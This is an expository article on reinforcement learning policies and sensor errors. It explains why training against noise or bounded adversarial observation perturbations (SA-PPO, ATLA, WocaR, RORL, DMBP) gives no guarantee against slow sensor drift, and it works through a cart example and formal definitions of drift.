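# Why policies robust to sensor noise or adversarial attacks can fail when their observations drift

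## Policies, observations and sensor errors

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions, such as a robot's motor commands, using the rewards those decisions bring. The result is a policy, a rule that turns the latest information about the world into the next action. On a physical machine, that information comes from sensors, which can be wrong. Some sensor errors vary around the right value and cancel out over time, but others stay the same, so a joint sensor that is off by two degrees in the morning is still off by two degrees in the evening. Robust training teaches policies to withstand noisy readings, and even readings that an attacker has falsified. It does not necessarily protect a policy whose sensors slowly drift out of calibration, because those errors persist in a particular direction.

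### States, actions and returns

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, divides the problem into an agent, which chooses, and an environment, which responds. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, a description complete enough that nothing more about the past would help to predict what comes next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end, for example one trip through a maze. The return is what the agent collects along the way:

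$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. In Murphy's example $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and the quicker route has the higher return. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the sum of the rewards.

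A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. Learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return. Control engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and they minimise costs rather than maximise rewards.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, treats a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. An unchanged policy running on the same robot in the same room can therefore face a new environment because one sensor has changed.

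### What the policy sees

So far the policy has observed the true state, but in practice it usually observes only part of it. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) hold that almost all real systems where one would want to use reinforcement learning are only partially observable. A plant, for example, has no gauge for the wear in its joints, the build-up in its pipes or the quality of its own gauges.

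The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It includes an observation function, which maps the true state of the world to what the agent's sensors report. The function may be exact, with one reading for each state, or it may allow for noise by giving the probability $O(x \mid s)$ of reading $x$ when the state is $s$.

Textbook treatments often hold the observation function constant. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) assumes that each state produces each reading with a fixed probability. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (Van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) puts a time index on the function, so its model can represent a sensor that changes. But its planner must either know the function at every step or learn from data that reflect it. Neither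 the function nor such data is available when a sensor starts to shift unexpectedly after training.

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current reading alone. Van Zuijlen and Antunes study such policies because they are simple and need little computation, but the best policy for a POMDP in general needs the whole history of readings and actions. Singh and colleagues show how much that history can matter, using a problem with two states that produce the same reading. In the first state, action A earns a reward $R$ and leads to the second state, while action B loses $R$. In the second state, B earns $R$ and leads back to the first, while A loses $R$.

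An agent that can see the state alternates between A and B and earns $R$ at every step, for a return of $R/(1-\gamma)$. A memoryless policy that always takes the same action for the same reading must choose either A or B forever. At best it earns $R$ once and then loses $R$ at every later step. The gap between the two returns is $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$. For $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 10 and −8, a gap of 18. Tossing a coin at each step does better, with an average return of 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate without seeing anything, and at worst it loses $R$ once before its actions match the states.

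Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe two common ways to give a policy memory. One is to feed it several recent readings at once, as in the game-playing program DQN, which takes in four video frames at a time. The other is to use a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from each step to the next.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Some of the experiments on shifting sensors use offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps and acts on a live system only after training. Each step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. This approach is useful where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in hospitals or cars. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used collection of such datasets, typically of about a million steps, each with a simulator for testing the finished policy. In its Maze2D tasks,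 a ball has to reach a fixed goal in a maze. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot and gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 before it.

An offline dataset reflects the condition of the sensors when it was recorded. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* that the first data from a machine may come from near-ideal conditions, with wear setting in later while the physics stays the same. A policy trained on those data has no examples of worn sensors to learn from.

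Rewards differ in size from task to task, so Fu and colleagues convert returns to a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of a reference expert} - \text{return of a random policy}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135, so a return of about 5,927 scores 50.

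The "expert" in HalfCheetah is a policy produced by a strong learning algorithm, while in Maze2D it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data. A learned policy can beat that controller, so scores can exceed 100. They can also fall below 0. On the large Maze2D layout, the average scores that Ada and colleagues report for different methods and conditions range from −2.3 to 139. AntMaze gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so a score of 60 means roughly that the robot reached it in 60 out of 100 episodes.

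### A cart with one sensor

A small control problem is enough to compare sensor errors. A cart on a straight track has to hold position zero. Its state is its true position $s$, in centimetres. The action $a$ is the distance the cart moves in one step, so its next position is $s + a$. The reward is $-s^2$, which is 0 at the target and $-100$ at a distance of ten centimetres. The policy's only information about the position is a reading $o$ from one sensor.

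Suppose the policy is memoryless and moves the cart back by half the position the sensor reports, $a = -o/2$. With a perfect sensor, a cart that starts at 8 cm moves to 4 cm, then 2, then 1, and keeps approaching zero.

### Six kinds of sensor error

People who calibrate sensors have a compact way of writing down what can go wrong. Barcelo-Ordinas, Doudou and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks*, describe a simple sensor by

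$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ is the true value and $Y$ the reading. In a perfect sensor $\beta_0$ is 0, $\beta_1$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is always 0.

**Zero-mean noise** is the term $\varepsilon$, a new random error in each reading that is as likely to be too high as too low. Accelerometers used to monitor buildings and bridges for damage have this noise. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) simulates it by adding random numbers with an average of zero to the acceleration signal. If the measured quantity stays constant, averaging many readings removes most of the noise.

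A **constant offset** is a nonzero $\beta_0$. It makes every reading wrong by the same amount, so averaging doesn't remove the error. The simplest way to find the offset is to read the sensor when the true value is known to be zero. Ada and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot with a calibration offset on each joint that is reset every day. Any error left after one calibration remains until the next.

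A **scale error** is a $\beta_1$ other than 1, so the error grows with the measured quantity. Electrochemical gas sensors lose or gain sensitivity as they age, and Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues cite a data sheet that gives a change of at most 5% a year. Far larger scale errors occur. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) takes factors of 0.3 to 0.7 from the aerospace literature, meaning that a faulty sensor reports 30% to 70% of the true value.

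**Slow drift** is a gradual change in $\beta_0$ or $\beta_1$. Heat is one cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists calibration that shifts with temperature among the faults of the sensors a car uses to perceive its surroundings. Drift can be hard to notice. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) describes a program that monitors instruments measuring mixed flows. It forecasts what the meter should read, subtracts the forecast from the actual reading, and raises an alarm when the average or the spread of the difference passes a threshold. A loss of precision widens the spread, and a sudden offset makes the average jump. Under simulated linear drift, however, the spread stayed constant and the average rose very slowly, so the fault could be mistaken for a real change in the flow.

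**Dropout** is the loss of the signal, as when a cable works loose from an accelerometer. The electronics determine what the policy then receives. In real installations, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues often saw sensors drop out, with the system sending the agent a default value instead, or freeze at one value for a while. They simulated both faults in four control tasks, from swinging up a pole to making a humanoid walk, with two learning algorithms. Both faults markedly lowered final performance, even though the agents encountered them during training.

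An **adversarial perturbation** is an error that a person or search algorithm chooses in order to do harm. One physical example is GPS spoofing, in which false satellite signals give a drone the wrong position. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) models spoofing alongside ordinary sensor faults. In training and testing, the attacker is usually an algorithm that can change each reading by up to a fixed amount. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* separates training against such attacks from its list of sensor faults because the attacks do not follow the pattern of any particular fault.

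The six errors might look like this over four successive steps with the cart at a true position of 10 cm. The error sizes are arbitrary.

| Error | Readings in cm |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 |
| Zero-mean noise | 10.4, 9.7, 9.8, 10.1 |
| Constant offset of 1 cm | 11.0, 11.0, 11.0, 11.0 |
| Scale error of 5% | 10.5, 10.5, 10.5, 10.5 |
| Slow drift of 0.1 cm per step | 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 |
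| Dropout, default value 0 | 10.0, 0.0, 0.0, 10.0 |
| Adversarial perturbation of up to 1 cm | anything from 9.0 to 11.0, whichever does most harm |

At 10 cm, the offset and the scale error seem to differ only in size. At position zero, where the cart is supposed to stand, the scale error vanishes but the offset is still 1 cm. A dropout is a problem because it makes the sensor read zero, and this policy doesn't move the cart when the reading is zero.

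Terminology varies between fields, which can mislead anyone comparing results. An offset is often called a bias, but Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic error, including scale errors. The drift scenario in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* draws on records of constant bias, between 1.2% and 60% of the nominal value. The terms overlap because drift and offset are physically related. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* notes that earlier drift can leave a constant offset. A sensor that creeps by a tenth of a millimetre a day also has a practically constant offset within any one hour.

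Test suites do not always include sensor drift. The one that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built has noisy, stuck and dropped sensors, but no drifting ones. Physical quantities such as the length of a pole or the friction at a contact can change slowly from episode to episode, including in a cycle that imitates equipment wearing out and being replaced.

Suppose the cart's policy passes its tests with noisy and attacked readings, and its position sensor then shifts a little each day. What can we infer from those tests about how the policy will handle this drift?

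## What training against noise and adversarial attacks guarantees

The conclusions we can draw from a test depend on which false readings it included, just as those we can draw from a proof depend on its assumptions. Most of the robust training methods below, which date from 2020 onwards, assume roughly that at every step the reading may differ from the true state by up to a fixed amount, in any direction. They differ in how they search for harmful readings and how they use them in training.

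### A decision process with false readings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe this setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an adversary $\nu$ between the world and the policy. One step goes as follows:

1. The world is in the true state $s$.
2. The adversary picks a false reading $\nu(s)$ from the perturbation set $B(s)$, which lists every false reading it may use in that state.
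3. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a$ from the false reading.
4. The world moves to its next state, and pays the reward, according to $a$ and the true state $s$.

The adversary therefore affects the world only through the policy's actions. For example, a false GPS signal can make a self-driving car steer into a wall.

In the experiments, the perturbation set is usually a box around the true state:

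$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference in any one sensor value, and $\epsilon$ is the radius. In the table of the cart's sensor errors, the attacker had a radius of 1 cm. On a robot with 17 sensor values, all 17 can be wrong by $\epsilon$ at the same time.

The set limits each reading separately, so the error at one step doesn't limit the error at the next. For their proofs, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. They leave adversaries that change over time to future work.

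### The worst-case value

The worst-case value $\tilde{V}(s)$ is the expected return of a fixed policy that starts in $s$ and faces the most harmful adversary the perturbation set allows. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\bigr]$$

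Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and $R$ is the reward. The false reading $\hat{s}$ appears only in the policy, while the movement and the reward depend on the true state $s$. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\tilde{V}$ converges to the true $\tilde{V}$.

For the cart with $a = -o/2$, let the radius be 1 cm, the discount factor 0.9 and the starting position 1 cm. If the adversary reports a position of 0 at every step, the cart never moves and loses 1 per step, for a return of $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$. No sequence of allowed readings can push the cart further out than 1 cm, so −10 is the worst-case value. With a perfect sensor, the return is about −1.29.

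Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem. The adversary's action is the false reading, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. A worst adversary therefore exists, and it can be deterministic.

### Why there may be no best memoryless policy

Finding the best policy is harder, because the worst adversary changes with the policy. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving earns a reward of 1 in the first state, staying earns 1 in the second and third, and any other action earns 0. The adversary may report any of the three states to the agent, and the discount factor is 0.99.

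Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from the first state and stays in the second, earning a return of 100. The adversary reduces this return to zero by reporting the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is anywhere else, so that every action is wrong.

The worst-case values of three policies that ignore the reading are:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
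|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as each of these from every starting state. To earn 100 from the second and third states, it would always have to stay there. To earn anything from the first state, it would sometimes have to move when the reading is "state 1". But then the adversary can report "state 1" in the other two states and reduce their values below 100. No memoryless policy can do both, so this problem has no optimal memoryless policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest policies that use the history of readings as one possible solution.

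### Adding noise or attacks to the training data

Noise injection, the simplest form of robust training, adds a random error to every reading and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. The errors usually have zero mean and are independent from one reading to the next. The policy learns to earn a high average return under that noise distribution, but the training does not guarantee a minimum return for any particular sequence of errors.

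A harsher version of this training replaces the random errors with attacks. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When tested with correct readings, ordinary PPO earned a return of 3,168. Agents trained with attacks at half of the steps earned 174, and those trained with attacks at every step earned 6, so they had hardly learned the task. The researchers found that this kind of training was often unstable.

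### Smoothness penalties: SA-PPO

Another approach is to make the policy's action depend less on small differences between readings. Zhang and colleagues justify it with a bound on the return an adversary can take away:

$$\max_s \bigl[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\bigr] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\bigr), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

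$V$ is the value with correct readings. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures how much a false reading changes the policy's action probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change).

The bound is proven but loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800. If a false reading can change the action probabilities by 1%, the bound allows a loss of 198, even though no policy can earn more than 100. The bound is mainly useful for identifying the quantity to keep small, which is how much a false reading can change the action probabilities.

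Their method SA-PPO does this in three steps. It runs the policy and collects the states it visits. For each state, it searches the perturbation set for the reading that changes the average action most. It then adds this penalty to the usual PPO objective:

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \bigl(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\bigr)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average action and $\Sigma$ describes its random spread. The search can use noisy gradient steps, which may miss the worst reading. It can also use a convex relaxation, which calculates limits on the network's output for all readings in the set. Those limits may be too wide, but they include every possible action.

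SA-PPO applies a separate penalty to each state, so it does not train on sequences of linked errors. The radius, measured in normalised sensor values, is 0.05 for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid. Versions of the method for other learning algorithms use radii from 0.05 to 1.5 on robot tasks and 1/255 of the brightness range on Atari video games.

On Humanoid, SA-PPO raised the return under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074, and the return without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. On Hopper, the gain under attack was smaller, from 734 to about 1,400.

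A smooth policy can still be fragile because the penalty measures changes in the action, not their consequences. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. On that route, even a tiny change in action can be disastrous.

In the cart example, changing the policy from $a = -o/2$ to $a = -o/4$ halves the effect of a false reading on the action. But an adversary that reports 0 still holds the cart at 1 cm, and the worst-case value is still −10. The return with a perfect sensor worsens from −1.29 to −2.03 because the smoother policy corrects the cart's position more slowly.

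### A learned attacker: ATLA

Finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision problem, so reinforcement learning can train one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this in a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The adversary is a neural network that takes in the true state and outputs an error, which the method limits to the perturbation set. The adversary trains against the current policy, with the agent's losses as its rewards. The policy then trains on the adversary's false readings, and the cycle repeats.

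Such an attacker can plan ahead, unlike earlier ones. Under a strong earlier attack, simulated robots stopped moving and earned a small positive return. The learned attacker made them run the wrong way and earn a large negative return. Because it plans ahead, its errors at successive steps may well be related. But its constraints don't require this, and it can completely reverse an error from one step to the next, which a temporally coupled perturbation would not allow.

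In ATLA, the agent faces a POMDP when the attacker is fixed, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a recurrent policy and found that it could be more robust than a memoryless one.

Liang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the method. Training a second network requires many extra steps in the environment, and the attacker may fail to find the worst errors, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Their example is a Walker2d policy trained with PA-ATLA, a later version with a stronger attacker. Under attack, the policy earned a high return by jumping on one leg, which they take as a possible sign that it had adapted to one particular attacker.

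### Estimating the worst case directly: WocaR

Liang and colleagues propose to do without the attacker. Their worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR) first works out which actions the false readings could cause:

$$A_{adv}(s) = \{a : \pi(\hat{s}) = a \text{ for some } \hat{s} \in B(s)\}$$

At a true position of 1 cm, with a radius of 1 cm, the cart's sensor can read anything from 0 to 2 cm, so the policy $a = -o/2$ can move the cart back 0 to 1 cm. For a neural network, a convex relaxation gives a set that contains all the possible actions and perhaps some impossible ones.

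A critic is a network that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. WocaR trains a second critic on the worst case, with the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} Q(s', a')$$

The policy learns to choose actions that score well with both critics. Finally, WocaR adds a smoothness penalty that has more weight in states where the choice of action matters more, as measured by the gap between the highest and lowest $Q$ in that state. In the video game Pong, for example, the gap is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle.

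WocaR trains on imagined errors, one at every future step, and it also sets no limit on how much the error can change between steps. Liang and colleagues use the same radius as most earlier papers for the robot tasks, and 1/255 and 3/255 for Atari. On Walker2d, WocaR earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training steps.

With exact calculations, the second critic would give the true worst-case value. The relaxation makes its estimate more cautious. But the critic is a network trained on a limited number of samples, so its output is an estimate and not a proof.

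### Conservative smoothing for offline data: RORL

An offline agent cannot practise against an attacker, because it has only its dataset. False readings can also lie outside the data, where critics tend to overestimate returns. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with three additions to the training objective.

One addition makes the critic smoother. For a recorded state $s$ and a false reading $\hat{s}$, let $\delta = Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(s,a)$ be the change in the estimated return. The method searches for the reading with the largest penalty, which is $0.8\,\delta^2$ if the estimate rises and $0.2\,\delta^2$ if it falls. This penalises overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. A second addition penalises changes in the policy's action, much as SA-PPO does.

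The third addition lowers the estimated return for false readings combined with actions the current policy would take. The method has ten critics and lowers the estimate more where they disagree more. In tests under attack on Walker2d data, removing this addition hurt performance the most.

In practice, RORL draws 10 or 20 random readings from the perturbation set around each recorded state and uses the worst of them for smoothing. It treats each recorded state separately, so the errors don't form a sequence over time.

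Yang and colleagues use two groups of radii. For benchmark runs without test errors, the smoothing radii are between 0.001 and 0.01. For attack experiments, the radii are larger and differ between the parts of the method:

| Dataset | Critic smoothing | Policy smoothing | Lowered estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.03 | 0.05 | not used |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
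| Hopper, medium | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The tests used attacks with radii of up to 0.3, well beyond those in training. All these radii apply after rescaling each sensor value to a standard deviation of 1. If the cart's recorded positions had a standard deviation of 20 cm, a radius of 0.05 would allow an error of up to 1 cm, and a radius of 0.005 an error of up to 1 mm.

### Cleaning the reading first: DMBP

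The diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) leaves the policy as it is and tries to repair the reading. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, use a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise in a noisy input so that it can remove the noise in small steps. During training, they take a correct state $s$ from the dataset and mix in Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde{s} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\, s + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha}\; z$$

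Here $z$ is a new random draw at each step, and $\bar\alpha$ sets the noise level. The schedule keeps that level low because the model is meant to correct readings rather than generate new ones.

When the policy runs, DMBP combines the current reading with the last action and its own earlier estimates of the state. It denoises the reading 50 times in parallel and passes the average to the policy. An error in one estimate can carry over into the next, so the model also trains on short sequences in which it continues from its own estimates. DMBP uses the links between successive states, but the noise it learns to remove is independent from one step to the next.

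Yang and Xu tested it with Gaussian noise at standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.15, and with uniform noise and two kinds of attack at radii in the same range. They did not normalise the sensor values, so these figures are not comparable with RORL's. Gaussian noise also has no maximum size, and at a standard deviation of 0.10, about a third of the errors in each sensor value are larger than 0.10.

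The denoiser, DMBP, often raised scores substantially. On a Hopper dataset, Diffusion-QL, an offline method without special protection, had a normalised score of 95.7 with correct readings and 25.9 with noise of 0.10. DMBP raised the noisy score to 85.9. Its effect on RORL varied. On HalfCheetah expert data, noise of 0.05 reduced RORL's score from 108.5 to 15.4, and DMBP brought it back to 55.7. RORL's recommended smoothing radius for that dataset is only 0.005 in normalised units, so the noise was probably far outside its perturbation set. On one Walker2d dataset, RORL lost nothing even with noise of 0.15, so it didn't need a denoiser. Under one attack on Hopper expert data, adding DMBP lowered RORL's score from 79.8 to 59.4.

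DMBP can also fill in missing sensor values, but in those tests it is given information about which values are missing. Its user needs some knowledge of the errors too, because, as Ada and colleagues point out, the number of denoising steps has to be set by hand for each scale and type of noise. *ADG* (2025) notes that the training data must also be clean.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) combines a similar denoiser with training for the worst case. Its diffusion model brought attacked readings closer to the true states at all three attack strengths tested.

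### The errors each method trains on

| Method | Errors in training | Limit on change between steps | Radius or noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Random, usually with zero mean | None | Chosen by the user |
| SA-PPO | The reading that changes the action most | None | 0.05–0.075, normalised |
| ATLA | Chosen by a learned attacker | None | Mostly as for SA-PPO |
| WocaR | Imagined worst case at every future step | None | Mostly as for SA-PPO; 1/255 and 3/255 on Atari |
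| RORL | Worst of 10 or 20 random readings | None | 0.001–0.01 for benchmarks, 0.01–0.07 for attacks, normalised |
| DMBP | Gaussian noise, drawn afresh at each step | None | Tests at 0.05–0.15, not normalised |

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) presents a newer method for agents that learn from stored experience. Like most related research, it still relies on the basic assumption that each false reading lies within a box of radius $\epsilon$ around the true state.

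### Proofs, attack scores and noise scores

Papers use the word "robust" for three kinds of result, which differ greatly in strength.

A **proved bound** covers every error in the perturbation set. Apart from the loose bound on lost return, the most common kind is a certificate for a single action, which guarantees that no allowed reading would change that action. If every action in a run has a certificate, the adversary cannot affect the run. If some actions lack one, the adversary may be able to steer the agent into a more vulnerable state, a danger that single-action certificates do not measure.

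A **score against an attacker** covers only the errors that attacker found, so the true worst-case value can be lower but never higher. Liang and colleagues tested SA-DQN, the Atari version of SA-PPO, and WocaR in the game BankHeist at a radius of 3/255. SA-DQN scored 1,176 under a common gradient-based attack and 489 under a stronger, learned attack. WocaR scored 1,214 under the first attack and 754 under the second.

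A policy can also score well under attack without any certificates. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues trained one version of SA-DQN that kept the maximum score of 21 under attack, although none of its actions had a certificate. The policy may have been safe in practice, but the certificate calculation could not prove it.

A **score under random noise** is the weakest evidence of the three. On Walker2d, ordinary PPO looked robust to random errors, earning 4,480 compared with 4,620 with correct readings, but it earned 914 under attacks of the same radius. Offline methods show a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues averaged normalised scores over error sizes from 0 to 0.3 on Walker2d data. Under random errors, RORL scored 94.1 and EDAC, a method without smoothing against false readings, scored 95.1. Under the strongest attack, RORL scored 43.3 and EDAC scored 35.9, a benefit of RORL's training that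 the test with random noise did not show.

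## What it means for an observation function to drift

The perturbation sets in robust training do not depend on time, so they allow the same false readings on the first day as on the thousandth. Drift is a change in the observation function between those days, so its definition must include time.

### A definition with a time index

Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, review methods for agents that keep learning while their problem changes. They describe the most general version of such a problem by letting every part of it depend on time:

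$$(\mathcal{S}_t,\ \mathcal{A}_t,\ p_t,\ r_t,\ \mathcal{O}_t,\ x_t)$$

These are the possible states, the possible actions, the transition function (the probability of moving from one state to another), the reward function, the observation space (the set of possible readings) and the observation function. The *scope* of a change is the set of parts that change.

Drift is a change whose scope includes the observation function but not the transitions or the rewards. If $x_t(o \mid s)$ is the probability of reading $o$ at time $t$ when the true state is $s$, then

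$$x_t(o \mid s) \neq x_{t'}(o \mid s) \ \text{ for some } t, t', o, s, \qquad \text{while } p \text{ and } r \text{ stay the same.}$$

Drift is measured relative to the training data, so a sensor that shifted between training and deployment has drifted even if it has not changed since.

The observation space usually changes too. If the cart's track runs from −50 to 50 cm and the sensor has an offset of 3 cm, the readings run from −47 to 53 cm. Ada and colleagues therefore include both the observation function and the observation space in the scope. Most research on changing problems studies changes in rewards and transitions, and Khetarpal and colleagues describe changing observation functions as under-explored.

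### What drives the change

The *driver* is the cause of the change. It is *passive* if the agent's behaviour does not affect it, as when the weather warms a sensor. It is *active* if the change depends on what the agent does, as when a robot knocks its own joint sensor out of alignment, and *hybrid* if both kinds of cause contribute. A driver is *stationary* if conditions vary but their statistics stay the same. Ada and colleagues study only passive drift.

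*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy robot to show why the cause of drift matters. The robot can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which slightly lowers the next day's return for both. A method that assumes the robot's actions don't cause the drift will attribute the falling returns to outside causes. It will have the robot run every day, because running always earns more on the day itself, and this increases the damage. Motors are part of the robot's dynamics, but running could jolt a sensor out of calibration in the same way.

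Khetarpal and colleagues point out that nobody can learn from a problem that changes arbitrarily, so researchers have to assume some regularity. One common assumption limits the speed of the change:

$$|f(i,t) - f(i,t')| < C\,|t - t'|$$

Here $f$ is any part of the problem, $i$ is its input and $C$ is a constant. The condition does not limit the total change. A sensor that drifts by 0.1 cm per step satisfies it with $C = 0.2$, and after 1,000 steps the sensor is wrong by a metre. Another common assumption is that the problem stays fixed between change points, where it can jump by any amount. A daily calibration offset fits this pattern.

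### A sequence of problems

Many sensors change little during one episode but noticeably between episodes. Chandak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, models this as a sequence of POMDPs $M_1, M_2, \dots$, one for each episode. Each may have its own observation function, transitions, rewards and distribution of starting states. When an episode ends, the agent starts the next one in the next problem, and it may never meet the first problem again. The probability of each possible successor is

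$$\mathcal{T}(m,h,m') = \Pr(M_{i+1} = m' \mid M_i = m, H_i = h)$$

where $H_i$ is the record of everything that happened in episode $i$. With a passive driver, $h$ makes no difference. In the case of drift, the transitions and rewards are the same throughout the sequence.

One could object that drift needs no separate definition, because a fixed observation function on a larger state can describe a drifting sensor. Khetarpal and colleagues show that a problem with changing transitions and rewards is equivalent to an unchanging POMDP in which time is a hidden part of the state. Likewise, if the state is the pair $(s, b)$ of position and sensor offset, the observation rule $o = s + b$ never changes.

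Chandak accepts this description but doubts that it helps find a good policy. Algorithms for POMDPs typically need either independent episodes that start from a fixed distribution, or one long run in which the agent can return to earlier conditions. Chandak's example is a diabetes patient whose body absorbs glucose differently with age. The absorption rate isn't redrawn for each episode, and the patient never returns to an earlier age. An ageing sensor poses the same problem, which is a good reason to keep the sensor's condition separate from the state of the world.

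### The forms drift can take

| Form | Observation function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offset that is constant within an episode | $x_j(s) = s + b_j$ | A cart at 10 cm reads 11 throughout episode 1 and 8 throughout episode 2 |
| Ramp within an episode | $x_t(s) = s + kt$ | With $k = 0.1$, a cart at 10 cm reads 10.1 after one step and 20 after 100 |
| Changing scale | $x_t(s) = c_t\, s$ | As $c_t$ falls from 1 to 0.95, a cart at 10 cm reads 10, then 9.5 |
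| Changing measurement matrix | $x_t(s) = C(t)\, s$ | Several readings change together |

Ada and colleagues use the first form in their main experiments, where each state variable can have its own offset. They also test offsets that jump every 50 steps within an episode.

Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, simulate the last form. Their system has two state variables and two readings. Up to step 300, each reading equals its variable apart from a little noise. After that,

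$$C(t) = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \kappa(t) \begin{bmatrix} 0.35 & 0.10 \\ -0.10 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \kappa(t) = 1 - e^{-(t-300)/80}$$

The factor $\kappa$ rises from 0 towards 1, reaching 0.63 after 80 steps and 0.95 after 240. When the true state is $(1, 0)$, the readings move from $(1, 0)$ towards $(1.35, -0.10)$. The first sensor overstates its variable by up to 35%, and the second starts to respond to the first variable, which it should ignore. When both variables are zero, both readings are still correct, as they would be with a scale error. Nuchkrua and Boonto suggest sensor miscalibration, a changed viewpoint or a bias in touch sensors as possible causes.

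### Changes that are not drift

Nuchkrua and Boonto include two further scenarios in which the dynamics change instead of the sensors. The matrix that maps each state to the next changes abruptly in one and gradually in the other. The cart's dynamics would change if its wheels slipped and carried it only 80% of the intended distance. Moving the target from 0 to 1 cm would change the reward function.

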